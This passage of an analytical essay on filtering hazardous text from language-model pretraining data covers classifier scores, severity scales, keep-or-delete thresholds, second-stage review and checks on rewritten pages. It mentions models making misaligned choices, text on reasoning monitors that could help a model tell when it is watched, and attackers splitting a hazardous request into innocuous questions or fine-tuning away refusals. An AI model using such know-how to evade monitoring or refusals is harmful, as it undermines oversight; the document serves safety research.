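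The difference persisted after further training. The team trained the models to follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests and prefer better answers, then prompted them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The unfiltered model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Surprisingly, the model with added bad examples also behaved better than the unfiltered one, although adding bad examples late in training did lasting harm. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad examples early in training may make the behaviour easier to correct later, as Li and colleagues found with toxicity.

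Adding good examples takes little extra training. A model given 500 million tokens of them at the very end of pretraining made bad choices 15.2% of the time after the later training, close to the 13.2% for a model given ten times as many throughout pretraining. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven general tests. The study's main weakness is that the models only had to choose between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task. The team also had the resources for only one training run per mixture.

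Tice and colleagues would still remove some text, such as detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model detect when it is being watched. This text is dangerous because of the information it contains, which a model would retain even if it were also trained on stories about honest machines.

### Where the argument holds

Seeing harmful material is most useful when the harm lies in how a model behaves. A model can learn from an insult, a bigoted argument or a story about a deceitful machine without adopting it, provided that its training also shows what is wrong with it. Good examples can outweigh bad ones because both affect the same habit. Pages about laboratory safety do not outweigh a veldrine recipe, because a model can learn to be careful and still remember that the recipe calls for 80 degrees.

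A model can also recognise a dangerous request about veldrine without having seen the recipe, as long as it has learned that veldrine gives off a poisonous gas and that people might misuse it. It can learn both facts from harmless pages. This is a reason to redact or carefully rewrite documents rather than filter out the whole subject.

The argument is stronger for disguised requests. An attacker might ask separate questions about a salt, a solvent and a heating time without ever naming veldrine. A model that knows the recipe could recognize it from these questions, and Lee and colleagues found that models with more hazardous knowledge were better at deciding what to refuse. However, a developer who runs the model on its own servers can use a separate classifier trained on hazardous text to detect such requests, and leave that text out of the answering model's training data.

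Harmful hacking material is harder to separate from harmless material, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. Its usefulness to defenders is a reason to keep it, but that reason would apply even if the model never refused a request.

Developers who publish a model's weights gain the least from keeping hazardous text in the training data to improve refusals, because anyone can fine-tune the refusals away.

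## Whether a hazard score can support a choice between treatments

A developer who wants to use several treatments has to choose one for each page, usually based only on a hazard score. The developer could delete the pages with the highest scores, rewrite those in the middle and keep the rest. Whether this plan makes sense depends on what the score measures.

### How sure and how bad

A classifier trained on pages labelled "hazardous" or "harmless" scores how likely a page is to be hazardous, while one trained on a graded scale estimates how bad the page is. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first may have a higher probability of being unsafe, although a reader might consider the second more severe. The Gemini interface blocks text based only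 on probability. The filters described in Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for its cloud customers, give each category of harm separate scores for probability and severity.

Sorting pages by confidence guards against the classifier's mistakes, while sorting them by severity matches the treatment to the danger. Suppose a classifier puts the probability of hazard at 90% for a forum post that boasts about bombs without explaining how to make one, and at 30% for a calmly written paper on making a virus more transmissible. A developer who reads these numbers as severity would delete the post and treat the paper mildly. But if the post would do 1 unit of harm and the paper 1,000, the expected harm is 0.9 for the post and 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 for the paper.

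A severity scale designed for toxic text leads to the same mistake. The policy in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), a study of language models as safety judges, rates neutral informational content about violence and hate as low severity. That is reasonable for a history of riots, but a scale like this would also rate the virus paper as low severity, because the paper is neutral and informational too.

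*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, has a more suitable scale. It combines two four-level ratings into a severity from 1 to 5. One rates intent, from purely defensive to explicit weaponisation. Questions that seek a basic understanding of a mechanism get a severity of 1 to 3, and questions about dual-use optimisation, such as maximising yield, get 2 to 5. A question can therefore get a 5 without explicitly seeking a weapon. A developer would have to adapt the criteria to web pages, because people may write dangerous papers with no bad intent.

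### Where classifiers draw the lines

HarmFormer, Mendu and colleagues' small model, labels each page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. These are its results for the toxic class.

| Kind of harm | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hate and violence | 59% | 44% |
| Ideological harm | 64% | 57% |
| Sexual content | 92% | 88% |
| Illegal activities | 77% | 75% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 88% | 88% |
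| Toxic overall | 88% | 81% |

HarmFormer does well on sexual content, which has a distinctive vocabulary, but misses more than half of the toxic pages about hate and violence. Most of its false positives are pages that report a hateful or violent incident. A classifier has to identify the writer's attitude to the events to distinguish a report from an endorsement. GPT-4o, which supplied the training labels, had trouble with the same pages.

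These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o. When two human experts labelled 491 pages, GPT-4o found 79% of those they considered toxic. If HarmFormer finds 81% of what GPT-4o finds, it could find as little as 64% of what the experts would. The team had also removed many safe pages from the test data, so precision would be lower on the web. For example, if 30% of the test pages were toxic, the same error rates on a corpus with 3% toxic pages would give a precision of about 35% instead of 88%.

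HarmFormer has no category for weapons, and its distinction between topical and toxic text is unsuitable for filtering hazardous knowledge. Mendu and colleagues list tutorials on ethical hacking as topical, so a filter based on their classes would keep them, even though a tutorial for defenders can teach an attacker the same technique.

Grading severity seems to be harder still. Maini and colleagues compared their combined scorer with GPT-4o-mini on a scale from 0 to 5. The scorer caught 95% of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or higher, but gave a score below 3 to a quarter of those that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or higher. Its F1 score, averaged over the six grades, was only 0.36, while the best single model reached 0.45. The scorer is therefore good enough for deciding whether a page needs attention, but not how much. The team deliberately favoured catching unsafe pages over grading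 them correctly, so a scorer built for grading might do better.

*SciHazard* reports more encouraging results for a committee of language models. In a check of the committee's severity labels, every disagreement was between adjacent levels. The paper concludes from this that there were no systematic errors, but a committee that always graded one level too low would pass the same test. An error of one level can also lead to the wrong treatment if the developer rewrites pages at level 3 and deletes them at level 4.

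### When it pays to keep a fraction

Suppose a flagged page is hazardous with probability $p$. Keeping it costs $H$ if it is hazardous and is worth $B$ if it is harmless. Keeping a fraction $w$ of such pages then yields, per flagged page,

$$w\,\big[(1-p)B - pH\big]$$

The part in brackets does not depend on $w$. If it is positive, the developer should keep every page, and if it is negative, the developer should keep none. In the example of 10 million documents, $p$ is 8.7% for flagged pages. If a hazardous page does 5 times as much harm as a harmless one does good, keeping all the flagged pages yields $0.48B$ per flagged page, keeping a tenth yields $0.05B$ and deleting them yields nothing. If it does 100 times as much harm, the yields are $-7.8B$, $-0.78B$ and 0, so keeping a tenth is the second-best option in both cases.

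Being unsure whether a page is hazardous is therefore no reason to downsample it, because $p$ already accounts for the doubt. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't help either, since the developer can use the average of the possible values of $H$. Severity matters because it moves the cut-off. The developer should keep a page only if

$$p < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

which is about 9% if $H$ is 10 times $B$, 1% if it is 100 times and 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. A grave hazard justifies deletion even when the classifier is fairly sure that the page is harmless.

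O'Brien and colleagues rejected any document that their classifier scored above 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the mid-training text. If the score were a true probability, this very low cut-off would suit a developer who thought that keeping a hazardous page was 94 times as bad as losing a harmless one.

But a raw score is rarely a true probability. About 34% of the documents that trained this classifier were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web. If the classifier's scores $s$ were accurate for a mixture with a hazardous share $\pi_0$, then for pages with a share $\pi$ Bayes' rule gives

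$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \cdot \frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

If 1% of the pages that reached the classifier were hazardous, a page scoring 0.5 would have only a 2% probability of being hazardous. The cut-off of 0.0105 would then imply a ratio of harm to benefit of about 4,800. Before using the decision rule, a developer has to label a sample of real flagged pages to find out what probability each score corresponds to.

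O'Brien and colleagues also built a filter with a cut-off of 0.5, which removed 2% of the mid-training text. So roughly 3% of the text scored between the two cut-offs, and a graded scheme would give these pages a milder treatment. The team released a model trained with the higher cut-off but left it out of their published tests. Comparing it with the model that used the lower cut-off throughout would show how much a model learns from the pages in between.

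### How a learning threshold changes the answer

The calculation above assumes that each additional hazardous page does the same harm. If a model learns a recipe only after training on enough pages that contain it, keeping a few of those pages might do no harm.

Suppose the veldrine recipe appears on 20 pages and the classifier flags 19 of them. At the error rates in the example, it also flags about 200 harmless pages. Suppose also that each harmless page is worth 1, and that the harm is 10,000 if the model learns the recipe. The developer keeps each flagged page with probability $w$. The table shows the expected yield if the model must train on 10 of the recipe pages to learn the recipe, and if it needs only 2.

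| Share kept | Model needs 10 pages | Model needs 2 pages |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | +20 | −8,629 |
| 25% | −237 | −9,908 |
| 50% | −6,662 | −9,900 |
| 100% | −9,800 | −9,800 |

With a threshold of 10, keeping a tenth of the pages is better than keeping all or none. The gain is only 20, however, and a developer who assumes a threshold of 10 when the true threshold is 2 would have a loss of more than 8,000 instead. The threshold also appears to fall as models grow.

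Diminishing benefits can also justify keeping a fraction. If the benefit of the harmless pages grows with the square root of the share kept, the best share is

$$w^* = \left(\frac{(1-p)B}{2pH}\right)^2$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. With $p$ at 8.7%, this is 7% if $H$ is 20 times $B$, but only 0.3% if $H$ is 100 times $B$. The developer may as well delete everything in the second case.

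Unlike downsampling, redaction and rewriting can remove a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Suppose rewriting preserves 90% of the value of a harmless page and 10% of the harm of a hazardous one, and $H$ is again 100 times $B$. Ignoring the cost of rewriting, it is the best treatment when $p$ is between about 0.1% and 8.3%. Below that range, keeping the page unchanged is better, and above it, deletion is better. A middle bucket based on confidence therefore makes sense here, provided the rewriter is as good as assumed.

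Some pages, such as those on gene therapy vectors, don't fit this calculation because they are both useful and dangerous. A score of 0.5 would not mean that such a page has an even chance of being harmless, and the developer has to weigh its benefit directly against its harm. Rathi and Radford admit that such text is hard to filter well, but still consider filtering safer than relying on today's safeguards after pretraining. They suggest that a developer could later retrain a model on dual-use material at reasonable cost, while an attacker would find this expensive.

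### A second look at flagged pages

A developer could also spend more to find out which flagged pages are hazardous. Suppose a more accurate but more expensive reviewer, human or machine, reads all 109,400 flagged pages in the example. It rejects 95% of the hazardous pages and 5% of the harmless ones, and the developer deletes every page it rejects.

| Treatment of flagged pages | Hazardous pages in the corpus | Flagged harmless pages kept |
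|---|---:|---:|
| Delete all | 500 | 0 |
| Keep a random tenth | 1,450 | 9,990 |
| Review, then delete the rejects | 975 | 94,905 |

Review leaves fewer hazardous pages and keeps more harmless ones than keeping a random tenth does. Even a much worse reviewer, one that misses 10% of the hazardous pages and rejects half of the harmless ones, would leave the same 1,450 hazardous pages as random selection but keep five times as many harmless ones.

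Deletion can still be better than review. The pages that pass the better reviewer include 475 hazardous ones, about one for every 200 harmless ones. If keeping a hazardous page is more than 200 times as bad as losing a harmless one, the developer should delete even the pages that passed, or have someone review them again.

The cost is modest because the reviewer reads only 1.1% of the corpus. At the price *LittleLearner* estimated for a large model, labelling that share of 1.3 trillion tokens would cost about half a million dollars.

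O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach with a two-stage filter. Their list of 6,178 keywords caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but only 44% of its flags were correct when the set included ordinary web pages. A model whose training text all went through both stages averaged 30.5% on the two versions of the test of weapons-related biology, compared with 29.9% for a model whose text was filtered by keywords alone and 39.7% for a model trained on unfiltered text. On four general tests, the two-stage model averaged 57.4%, against 55.5% for the keyword-only model. More than half of that gain came from a test of predicting the last word of a passage, so the gain is weak evidence that the second-stage review saved useful science.

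Chen and colleagues, by contrast, gained nothing from having Claude 3.5 Sonnet review their small model's flags. One difference is that O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web pages that the keywords had flagged, and added these to the training examples for the classifier that served as their reviewer. A reviewer needs to be good at judging the pages that the first filter got wrong, which are harder than average, and a strong score on clean test documents does not establish that it is.

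### Checking a page after treatment

A developer who rewrites flagged pages might run the hazard classifier again and accept every page that now scores low. This is a weak check, because a classifier learns the cues that separate its training examples, and a rewriter can remove those cues and leave the hazardous content. The veldrine page might have scored high because of the words "poisonous gas" and its blunt instructions. If it were rewritten as a story about a careful chemist that kept the salt and the 80 degrees, it might score low and still teach the recipe. The classifier's 95% recall on original pages doesn't predict its recall on rewritten ones.

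The check is even weaker if the developer uses the score to choose between rewrites. Suppose a rewriter produces 18 versions of a page, as in the method of Shao and colleagues, and all of them keep the recipe. If each version has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly scored as safe, there is a 60% chance that at least one will be, and choosing the version with the lowest score would then select such a version.

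Using one classifier for both treatment and measurement can also hide failures. *DETER* used the same classifier to select training pages and to divide web pages into medical and non-medical test sets. The paper warns that the training selection and the test sets may share blind spots, so it adds tests on outside collections.

Maini and colleagues checked their rewrites by counting phrases from lists for each kind of harm, such as "nerve agent" and "toxic gas", and found far fewer of them than in the original pages. They note that the count should not fall to zero, since a text has to mention a harm to explain it. But explanations can't be told apart from instructions by counting phrases, so a history of chemical warfare might fail the check while a recipe that uses none of the listed phrases would pass.

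A better check would score a page by what a reader could do with it. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer people's questions, includes a rubric of this kind. A response fails if it brings someone with harmful aims measurably closer to them, even if the recipe is incomplete or comes with a perfunctory warning such as "use responsibly". A story about a careful chemist would rightly fail. However, the rubric also penalises naming specific chemicals or methods precisely enough to narrow an attacker's search, so "Never heat veldrine with salt" would probably fail too. The rubric is for responses, so a developer would need to test it on web pages before relying on it.

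The developer could also list the dangerous details on the original page, write a question about each, and have a strong model answer the questions with and without the rewritten page. If the rewritten page improves the answers, it still contains some of those details. The test only works if the model can't already answer the questions without the page.

Finally, people with the right expertise could read a sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of hazardous pages are still hazardous after rewriting, they would need to check about 300 of them and find that none are. Only 8.7% of flagged pages are hazardous in the example, so a random sample would need about 3,450 flagged pages to include 300 hazardous ones. If they sampled only pages that the better reviewer rejected in a second-stage review, about 470 would be enough, because 64% of those are hazardous. That sample would leave out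 the hazardous pages that the reviewer had passed.
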